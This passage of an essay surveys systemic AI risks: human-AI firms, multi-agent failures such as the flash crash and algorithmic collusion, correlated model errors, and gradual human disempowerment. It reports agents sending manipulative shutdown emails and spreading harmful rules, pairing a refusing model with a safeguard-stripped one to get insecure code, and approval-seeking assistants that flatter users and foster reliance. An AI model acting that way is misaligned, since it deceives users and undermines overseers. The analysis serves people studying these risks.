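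The comparison with mitochondria fits some of these composites better than others. If families inherited their AI for hundreds of generations, people might slowly lose abilities that the AI made unnecessary. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, calls such a loss a "complexity drain". For example, cells in animals and plants have fewer internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms, and some worker insects have no ovaries. McShea sees little sign of anything similar in people. Human brains may have shrunk over the last few thousand years, but that is weak evidence. A person can also still, in principle, survive alone in the wild, which none of a person's cells can do.

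The mitochondria comparison probably makes the danger sound slower and more permanent than it would be in a business. In a firm that copies itself, staff could lose most of their say over what the firm did without any change to their bodies or genes, and this might take a few years instead of thousands. The loss would also be much easier to reverse, since a new owner or a new law could give people their authority back.

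A more complex society does not always leave its members with less freedom. *Human societal development* predicts that a society's control over its members should increase as it becomes more like an organism. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, questions this, citing David Graeber and David Wengrow's finding that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, had complex social lives without much top-down control.

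### Thirty years and sixty models

One problem for inherited AI is that human generations are much longer than the time between AI models. If parents are about 30 when a child is born, and a supplier replaces its model every six months, the supplier will release about sixty new models before that child has children. Hardly anyone would want to use the AI their parents had at the same age. Families could hand down their data and settings and run them on each new model, but then much of the child's AI would come from the supplier and be the same as everybody else's. In terms of the formula, differences between families would be small, and children would inherit less of each difference.

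Firms that copied themselves would avoid most of this problem, because they could found copies every few months. They would still need many copies, because selection, as McShea explains, produces complex adaptations by testing huge numbers of variants at once. A bacterium can leave millions of descendants in a day, while even a firm that copied itself often might found three copies in a year.

People also design firms, and they don't have to wait for selection. If the owner of a firm that leaves 40 per cent of its decisions to AI sees a rival doing well at 60 per cent, the firm can change its own rules that afternoon. Rainey acknowledges that the line between evolution and design would be blurred. We can allow for design by adding a term, D, for changes that people make in every firm:

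R = h²S + D.

Suppose every firm in the example responds to a new model by handing over another 20 percentage points of its decisions. The next generation averages 70 per cent instead of 50. Selection accounts for 10 points of the rise from 40, and redesign for the other 20. Someone who knew only the two averages, 40 and 70, could not tell how much of the change was evolution. They would also need to know which firms had founded copies, and whether the copies resembled their parents more than they resembled unrelated firms.

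Selection still works on things people design, as dog breeding shows, but design also lets people oppose it. For example, an owner could require every copy of a human–AI group to have more human reviewers than its parent. But if those copies did worse in the market, there would soon be fewer of them.

### Whether societies have done this before

Biologists disagree about whether human societies have ever gone through a transition in individuality, even without AI. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers that reach very different conclusions. Davison and Michod argue that human culture has undergone a transition in which the new individuals are groups of connected traditions, such as those needed for hunting large animals. Andersson and Czárán propose that early human groups and their cultures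 became new units more than half a million years ago. Shavit and Sharon describe the beginning of farming as a transition. Carmel and colleagues say they put McShea's sceptical paper last to emphasise how speculative the field still is.

Part of the disagreement is about what changed. *Human societal development* looks for larger societies, more specialised roles and people who can't manage without each other. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* notes that proposals differ on whether the transition is mainly one of individuality or inheritance. It favours inheritance, with culture replacing genes as the main way of passing on useful information. That could be a major change without turning societies into individuals.

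Nejad Kourki argues that the theory of transitions in individuality does not apply to societies, because they rarely reproduce. They can spread, last longer than their neighbours or absorb them, but this is more like a tree growing than producing seedlings. People also learn from many others besides their parents, so it is hard to say which group a practice descends from. Nejad Kourki thinks Davison and Michod avoid the problem only by treating traditions as individuals, when traditions are more like traits.

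This is a strong objection to most claims about the past, but Schönfeldt's proposal would address it. A firm founded from another firm's agents would have a definite parent, and might inherit that parent's habits much more exactly than a village or a nation does. But McShea's other doubts would remain. He argues that human groups have fuzzy boundaries because people belong to families, clubs and professions that overlap. The staff of a copied firm would also belong to such groups, and its agents might run on the same model as all its rivals. He also notes that people can change roles, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell.

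Nobody seems to have shown yet that firms like this exist, let alone measured h² or S for them. The Max Planck Institute announced in June a workshop on the subject in Plön in November 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December.

Firms as a group could come to leave more decisions to AI even if none of them founds copies of itself. Suppose two firms of the same size leave 40 and 60 per cent of their decisions to AI, an average of 50 per cent. If the second firm grows to three times the size of the first, the average weighted by size rises to 55 per cent. McShea thinks that selection through growth is too weak to produce anything as intricate as an ant colony. But changing a single percentage takes little selection, and a firm can grow a great deal in a year.

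## How harm can spread through a system whose parts work as intended

A human–AI composite can do sudden damage without evolving. Even if each of the twenty-person firm's agents is safe alone and its staff are careful, the connections between them can cause harm.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions two Amazon sellers who ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook in 2011, because each used a simple program that based its price on the other's. This created a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Suppose that one program charges 0.998 times its rival's price, to undercut it slightly, and the other charges 1.27 times its rival's price, because its owner has better reviews. Each round then multiplies both prices by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.27, and a $50 book passes $20 million in the 55th round. If the second program charged 0.99 times its rival's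 price, both prices would fall slowly. Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed, so testing one program alone would not reveal that the two together could drive prices into the millions.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a feedback loop helped to cut the value of US shares by about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, completed the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

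Prices were already falling that day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against further losses. The contracts, called E-Minis, follow an index of large US companies. The fund used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule makes sense if high volume means many people want to buy. But many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon resold what they had bought, often to each other, and every resale added to the volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the fund's sales target for the next minute would be 1,800. If resales pushed the volume up to 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, even if no more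 people wanted to own the contracts.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures for the worst 15 seconds, just after 2:45. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The index fell another 1.7 per cent. Orders to buy, worth $6 billion at the start of the day, had shrunk to $58 million. According to *The Flash Crash*, a presentation on the same market, only 16 of the 15,422 traders that day were high-frequency traders.

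The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, recorded a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price rose by more than 40 points.

The fall had already spread from futures to individual shares, because some traders profit from price gaps between markets by buying whatever is cheaper and selling whatever is dearer. Many firms' programs stopped trading, as designed, when prices moved suspiciously fast, so that staff could check the data. With so few buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

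Most of these rules were reasonable for whoever followed them. A firm protects itself by pausing its trading when prices look wrong, but if most firms pause together, prices get worse. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation, and later research found that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but not caused it. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders that he meant to cancel, a tactic he had also used on the day of the crash. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but they don't explain why the fund's program sold faster as buyers disappeared.

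The market was also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part reached the others before people could intervene. Having a person nominally in charge may not help much at such speeds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

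### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The traders in the flash crash had no common aim and no agreement with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same aim get in each other's way | Two driving models, trained on US and Indian rules, failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without that training |
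| Conflict | Agents with different aims miss an outcome that would be better for all of them | In simulations of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, even the most advanced language models avoided collapse only 54 per cent of the time |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Pricing programs raised the profit margins of German petrol stations by 28 per cent where two stations competed |

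The driving experiment is a particularly clear example of parts that work as intended producing a bad result together, because each model followed a rule that works well in its own country. Collusion doesn't require anyone to misbehave either. If a petrol station's rival matches every price cut within minutes, cutting prices wins few customers, and a program that learns from its profits can discover this without contacting the rival. The German figures strongly suggest that the programs did so, though nobody could confirm it directly.

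The report also describes seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have different information or be unable to rely on each other's promises. Errors can travel through networks, and systems that adapt to each other can become unstable. Competition can favour aggressive or deceptive agents, and attackers can exploit the links between agents. The last condition is emergent agency, in which a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.

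Patchwork AGI would be an emergent ability on a very large scale. On a smaller scale, separate programs for planning experiments, predicting the properties of molecules and working out how to make them could together develop a dangerous chemical. In one experiment, researchers combined Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, with a weaker model whose safeguards they had removed. Each model alone produced the insecure code the researchers wanted less than 3 per cent of the time, but together they produced it 43 per cent of the time. The goal in this case isn't emergent, because a person has to want the result and arrange for the work to be split between the models.

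As an example of emergent goals, the report describes hypothetical moderation programs on a social network. Each program is meant to increase activity or remove unwanted posts, but together they push users' politics in one direction. Although this could do a lot of harm, the shift would be a side effect rather than a goal unless something in the network corrected programs that stopped pushing. The report identifies no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents and calls the whole subject speculative.

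### Errors that models share

A composite can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose each of a thousand companies has a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each day and the rest can help them. If the failures all come from one shared component, all thousand companies fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and testing one company would not reveal the difference.

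AI models share many of their errors, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models agreed when both were wrong, in datasets covering up to 349 models. If two models chose at random among three wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, so as models improve, the errors that remain may be more widely shared.

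Models often make the same mistakes, which makes it harder for them to check each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

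The twenty-person firm depends on agents to check its 96,000 repairs a day. If 1 per cent of the repairs contain a new flaw, and the checkers miss a tenth of those at random, 96 flawed repairs a day reach customers. If the checkers share the repairers' blind spots, they might miss 800. The staff read 2 per cent of the repairs and would come across about 16 of the 800, so they could still catch the problem, but only if they recognised a flaw that thousands of agents had accepted.

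Small errors can also build up as agents pass work along. Hammond's team had GPT-3.5, an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first and less than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite reduced the number of correct answers by only about 6 per cent, which might seem acceptable to someone who checked a single step.

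### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how trouble spreads among agents that do everyday work. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and nearly unrestricted use of their own virtual computers. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

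One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They kept going for at least nine days and designed a protocol for working together, and Flux set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely. Both agents were following instructions, and neither had been given a reason to stop. The conversation cost very little because it used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Such loops were not inevitable, since an earlier conversation between the same two agents ended by itself after about six minutes.

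Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server, and kept the ability to edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also shared the constitution with another agent without being told to, which gave the harmful rules a way to spread.

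Agents also used the same connections to warn each other. When one agent complied with a researcher's requests, another identified the requests as manipulation, and the two agreed on a safety policy. In a different test, an agent refused to broadcast malicious instructions, however the researcher disguised them.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show which failures were possible, and did not estimate how often they occur. Their cases are weaker examples than the flash crash of safe parts forming an unsafe whole, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble and some of the agents were gullible in ways a decent inspection would have caught, such as taking rules from a document that a stranger could edit.

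They do show how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible. A researcher wrote the rule about shutting down other agents, Ash sent the email, Ash's owner had given it the account, and other people had built the model and the software that let it change its own instructions. This is the "problem of many hands" again, and it can cause failures as well as make it harder to assign responsibility afterward. If each person is responsible for one part, it may be nobody's job to watch the whole system. In the flash crash, the fund could see its own sales but not how many of the other trades were the same contracts being passed repeatedly between traders.

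Larger networks could spread trouble quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a simulation of up to a million agents in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through ordinary conversations. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if every affected agent passes the instructions to one new agent per round, the instructions reach a million agents in 20 rounds and ten million in four more. People would have almost three weeks to respond before the instructions reached a million agents if each round took a day, but only 20 minutes if each took a minute.

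### The user and the recommender

People can be part of a feedback loop without noticing it. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi et al., 2023) studies the loop between users and recommenders, the systems that suggest what to watch, buy or read. Users' choices train the recommender, its suggestions influence what they choose next, and those choices train the next version. The paper focuses on recommenders because these systems affect so many people and leave a detailed record of what they suggested and what users did. Companies can also retrain them with little or no human oversight, so users and recommenders can change each other much faster than people and earlier technologies did.

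Suppose listeners like two songs equally, but by chance one gets slightly more plays in the first week. Half the listeners choose for themselves and split evenly. The other half play whatever a recommender suggests, which is always the song with more plays. In the second week, the leading song gets half of the first group and all of the second, or 75 per cent of plays. The new data seem to show that people prefer it three to one, although nobody's taste has changed. If people come to like a song more when they hear it often, their taste may then change to match the data.

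The recommender in this example accurately predicts what people will play, and the listeners get a song they like. The harm falls on the other musician, and on anyone who takes the figures as evidence of what people want. Real feedback loops are much harder to measure. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that studies often contradict each other because they use different data and methods. Experiments are difficult too, because users who see one version of a recommender can influence those who see another.

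### What a global catastrophe would take

The flash crash lasted about half an hour and is not known to have killed anyone. A similar failure could become a global catastrophe only if it reached far more of the world, struck essential systems, and caused irreversible damage.

A failure can be very large without meeting the other conditions. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The computers all depended on one supplier, as the twenty-person firm's customers do. But they were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and technicians could restart them by hand. Recovery would have been much harder if the same supplier had looked after most of the world's computers, including those the technicians needed, or if few people still knew how to do the work without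 AI.

Some damage is permanent however many skilled people are left. A missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price. In a simulation described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, language models controlled eight countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. These were older models in a game, so the result is weak evidence of what governments would let AI do. But it suggests that a feedback loop as fast as the one in the flash crash would be most dangerous in military decisions. No failure so far has met all the conditions for a global catastrophe, and any estimate of how likely one is would be conjecture.

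People often make systems more robust after a failure, which is a good reason for optimism. In 2012, US regulators approved limits on sudden movements in share prices, which the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) links directly to the flash crash. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how automatic rules halted all US share trading four times when the pandemic hit markets in March 2020. Trading resumed each time. Similarly, after a blackout in 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the US made its reliability standards for the power grid mandatory.

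These repairs have not been perfect. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 1,000 points within minutes in August 2015, with the new limits in place, according to Fortune's *The SEC Just Extended This Program to Stop Another ‘Flash Crash’* (2016). The limits also sometimes kept a share's price from recovering, according to Markets Media. But this is still a strong reply, because small failures usually come before large ones and give people a chance to learn.

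Learning from past failures offers less protection in systems of AI agents, because a lesson from one failure may be out of date once suppliers have replaced their models. It also requires enough people and equipment to survive the failure. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. If the same AI agents ran every country's grid, all the grids might fail together, leaving no neighbour able to supply power for a restart.

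## How people could lose influence without any AI seizing power

People could lose control of their society while the lights stay on, the shops stay full and elections take place on schedule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that this could happen. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence over society by small steps, as institutions come to depend less on people. It doesn't require any AI to seek power, or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

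### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much, though far from all, of what they want. People get some of this by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they depend on people to function. A café sells coffee to people who can afford it, and they can afford it because an employer needs their work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. This dependence may protect people more than voting does, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

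People could lose influence if AI makes their work unnecessary. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks that machines could not do. If AI can do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, there may be no such tasks left. Organisations already speed up work by not making it wait for people. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer qualified people and makes automation harder to avoid.

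Institutions that no longer needed people could drift away from what people want. Institutions today reward some harmful work, such as the tobacco industry's lobbying, and AI systems could do that work more effectively than people do.

Culture would lose a natural limit on how harmful ideas can become. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, so such an ideology could keep spreading. A small precedent is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would then act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

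The loss of influence could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people might be richer than they are today but have less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states they live in. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Extinction is a much more speculative claim than that institutions that didn't need people would serve them less well.

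### From wages to votes

Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce each other. One loop runs from the job market through the tax system to politics and back. Suppose AI doubles a country's income but takes over much of the work, and the government taxes wages and profits at 30 per cent.

| Billions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
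| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 48 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 60% | 20% |

The government's revenue has doubled, but only a fifth of it now comes from wages. Before the change, a general strike would have cost the government at least 60 per cent of its revenue, and probably most of the rest, because few businesses could make a profit without staff. Now a strike might cost it little more than 20 per cent. The government therefore risks less by ignoring workers and more by upsetting the owners of AI. If those owners ask for cheap electricity or weaker rules, it has good reason to agree. AI labour then becomes even cheaper, more employers switch to it, and wages fall again. The owners can also spend some of their profits persuading the public that these changes are good.

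One remedy is to tax the profits and give the money to citizens. This would work economically, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, instead of the government depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the economy would keep serving people only as long as the state did.

The early stages might not feel like a loss. In a simple projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first, while employers still need people for tasks AI can't do, and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters might be most content shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

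The best evidence for the political part of the loop comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also support many people who don't work. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay on how people avoid the argument, one reader asks why modern economies support so many of them, and another replies that people who take part in the economy care about relatives who don't. If so, pensioners are safe partly because society still needs their children, which would no longer be true if hardly anyone worked. However, pensioners also vote, and nothing in the table takes away anybody's vote.

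### Workers' share of income

The most obvious sign of this process would be a fall in workers' share of income. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of US GDP has been around 60 per cent for more than a century. In their milder scenario, it gradually falls towards zero as AI replaces human labour, even if people get richer. But a fall alone would not show that AI was the cause.

The 60 per cent includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The share that goes to employees alone fell by several percentage points between 1970 and the early 2010s, before large language models existed. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things.

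Employees' share of total income can fall even while their pay rises. If they earn 50 out of a total of 100 one year and 52 out of 105 the next, their share drops from 50 to 49.5 per cent. An AI boom could cause this without replacing any workers, by producing enormous profits for the companies that sell chips. A falling share would therefore be consistent with the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but also with several other explanations.

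A more informative test would be whether the share had fallen fastest in the industries where AI took over the most work, after allowing for earlier trends. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Those figures would track people's influence more closely than income does, since people could earn less than half of a country's income and still decide nearly everything, or could live comfortably on dividends while deciding almost nothing.

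### Whoever does the work

Competition drives much of this process, which doesn't depend on any particular company. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such processes in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A process is robust if it keeps going when someone drops out, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

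Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they no longer need anything from outside the web. Goods become very cheap, and the staff leave with generous retirement packages. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Antitrust law is little help because it is meant to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Eventually the companies use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

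Critch then retells the story in several ways, all with the same ending. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others follow or fall behind. Critch shows why making one company or AI system safer might not be enough, since its competitors would take over its role in the story. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, recommends looking instead at the structure of the market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions.

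A process like this is not a group agent, because nothing in the market needs to represent fast production as a goal. Critch also advises against treating such processes as agents, and thinks some of them could protect people.

The story is less clear about the owners. A fully automated company that did what its shareholders wanted could be just as efficient as its rivals, and its shareholders would want to preserve the oxygen they need to live. Critch assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that don't match anyone's wishes. Without that assumption, the story could only end the same way if the owners were in a race that they all wanted to stop but none of them could.

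### Small harms that add up

In the production web, the economy works extremely well almost to the end. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) focuses more on slow damage that leads to a breakdown. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk decisive if the catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI turning on people. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event pushes it into a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through greenhouse gas emissions that each seem negligible but are significant in total.

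Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has become normal in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. A country could probably survive either an attack on its power grid or mass unemployment on its own, but it might not survive both at once after people had stopped believing officials. A sudden failure like the flash crash could then trigger a collapse, and people might blame the collapse entirely on that failure.

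This account connects problems that researchers usually treat separately. If misinformation, privacy violations and job losses weakened a society's ability to recover, work on them would also be work on existential risk. However, the scenario is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how much damage of this kind a society can take. Its warning signs would also differ from those of gradual disempowerment. A country's prosperity and stability would be some evidence against an approaching collapse, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a country to be prosperous and stable while its people lose their influence.

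### Asking AI for advice

If people were about to lose their influence, a trustworthy AI could warn them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the fullest critiques of the argument, argues that presidents and the heads of AI companies would want to know. If researchers had learned to make AI honest and loyal, these leaders could ask whether a policy would leave them powerless, and choose a different one if so. The critique adds that giving decisions to such an AI might be good for people, and that refusing could be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

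This works only if people want honest advice, and the same critique describes a future in which they don't. Companies sell assistants that subtly flatter their users, and customers come to prefer the ones that play down long-term dangers. A minority still pays for truthful AI, but everyone else ignores its warnings because they see them as an attack on their way of life.

*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that whether people lose power by taking an AI's advice depends on how the advice affects them, for example whether it distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. If AI had these effects on people in human-AI teams, and those teams outcompeted people working alone, more and more important work could reflect values that people don't hold.

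Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical reason for caution. In Oberman's model, a person follows an AI's advice in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each round changes the fraction:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is how quickly the habit of relying on the AI fades, and η is how strongly the AI's messages encourage it. Suppose someone who can ignore any piece of advice starts by following it 10 per cent of the time, with δ at 0.05 and η at 0.1. They follow it 18.5 per cent of the time after one round and about 56 per cent after ten, and the figure levels off at 67 per cent.

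Oberman measures people's power by what they could still be sure of achieving whatever the AI said. If the AI can recommend anything that the person could do alone, this power never increases as ε rises, and it usually falls. An AI that is rewarded for approval can also gain by encouraging reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy in sessions of up to fifteen rounds is just to answer questions, but in sessions of sixteen it does better by building up reliance first. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes this incentive but doesn't undo the harm already done.

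The model is deliberately limited to one person and one AI, and it leaves out people who use advice to improve their own plans. Its AI seeks approval, so its results don't rule out that a truly loyal adviser would help. But many companies judge their assistants partly by whether users like them, and an assistant that users like could still leave them less able to manage without it.

### Owners, voters and kings

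*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that if AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the people who owned the machines. AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. People would also decide what culture got made, because they would be paying for it. The critique therefore predicts that power would end up with a small number of owners and officials, rather than everyone losing it. It tentatively estimates that scenarios in which all people lose power, even though AI does what its users want, are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

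But property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, and the tax example shows how a state's reasons to protect most of its citizens could weaken. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want, so the customers who pay for it don't fully control it. The essay on "shell games" argues that specialists tend to assume some other part of society will solve the problem. For instance, an economist might count on the government to redistribute income, while a political scientist might count on the economy to keep voters powerful.

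People could also keep legal control after losing real control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people will keep their votes and formal authority while institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and work around it. Similarly, British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. But British monarchs lost their power through open conflict, rather than gradually and without noticing. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled the country.

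The English landowners who lost influence to factory owners during the Industrial Revolution may be a better precedent. They started with most of the wealth and political connections, and they kept their land, but the new money came from elsewhere. Their influence still passed to other people, so history gives more support to the fear that most people will lose influence than to the fear that everyone will. People who own no shares in an AI company might lose influence in either case.

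### Whether people would put up with it

Governments could also limit the competition that drives people out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this would be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its promises, and honest AI could help them reach agreements. But the critique sees more danger in a world with around twenty leading AI companies, hundreds of others adapting their products, and rival AI industries in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. If only some countries adopt the rule, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

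The critique also suggests dealing with the problem later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That is a good argument if the process takes decades. But one reader of the "shell games" essay points out that "gradual" may mislead, since AI is improving so fast that the process could take only a few years, or even months.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that accounts like those of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh portray people as too passive. They describe only feedback loops that make things worse, but societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later. The direct effect of these attacks was often short-lived, but the workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at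 organising. People might also lose influence in some places and keep it in others, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

Resistance could itself be dangerous. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before any such AI exists, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This possibility makes a smooth loss of influence less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a good outcome more likely.

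Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments with AI-run surveillance and security forces could predict and suppress protest. Whether resistance works may therefore depend on when it happens. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI, and won limits on it because the studios still needed them to write scripts. Workers whose employers could already replace them with AI would have much less bargaining power.

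## Whether this is a different risk from a single misaligned AI

People could lose all influence over their society because one rebellious AI took it from them or because thousands of obedient AIs made them irrelevant. They might not care which had happened, but the difference would matter for prevention, because making AI obedient would prevent only the first.

Two tests help to tell such dangers apart. The counterfactual test is whether a danger would remain if every individual AI were aligned with its user. The remedy test is whether measures against a single misaligned AI would fail to reduce the danger, including testing a model before release, training it to be honest, monitoring it and being able to switch it off.

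### A flooded planning office

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that many institutions rely on large-scale action requiring time, labour or money. Suppose a town's planning office receives 50 objections a week and reads them all. Then every resident gets an AI assistant that can write a well-argued objection in a minute, and the office starts receiving 5,000 a week. The assistants are doing what their users want, and the users have every right to object. But the office can no longer read everything, so it may miss the one letter that mentions a gas main.

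This problem passes both tests, though it is far from catastrophic. It arises even though every assistant is aligned with its user, and checking the assistants one by one would find nothing wrong.

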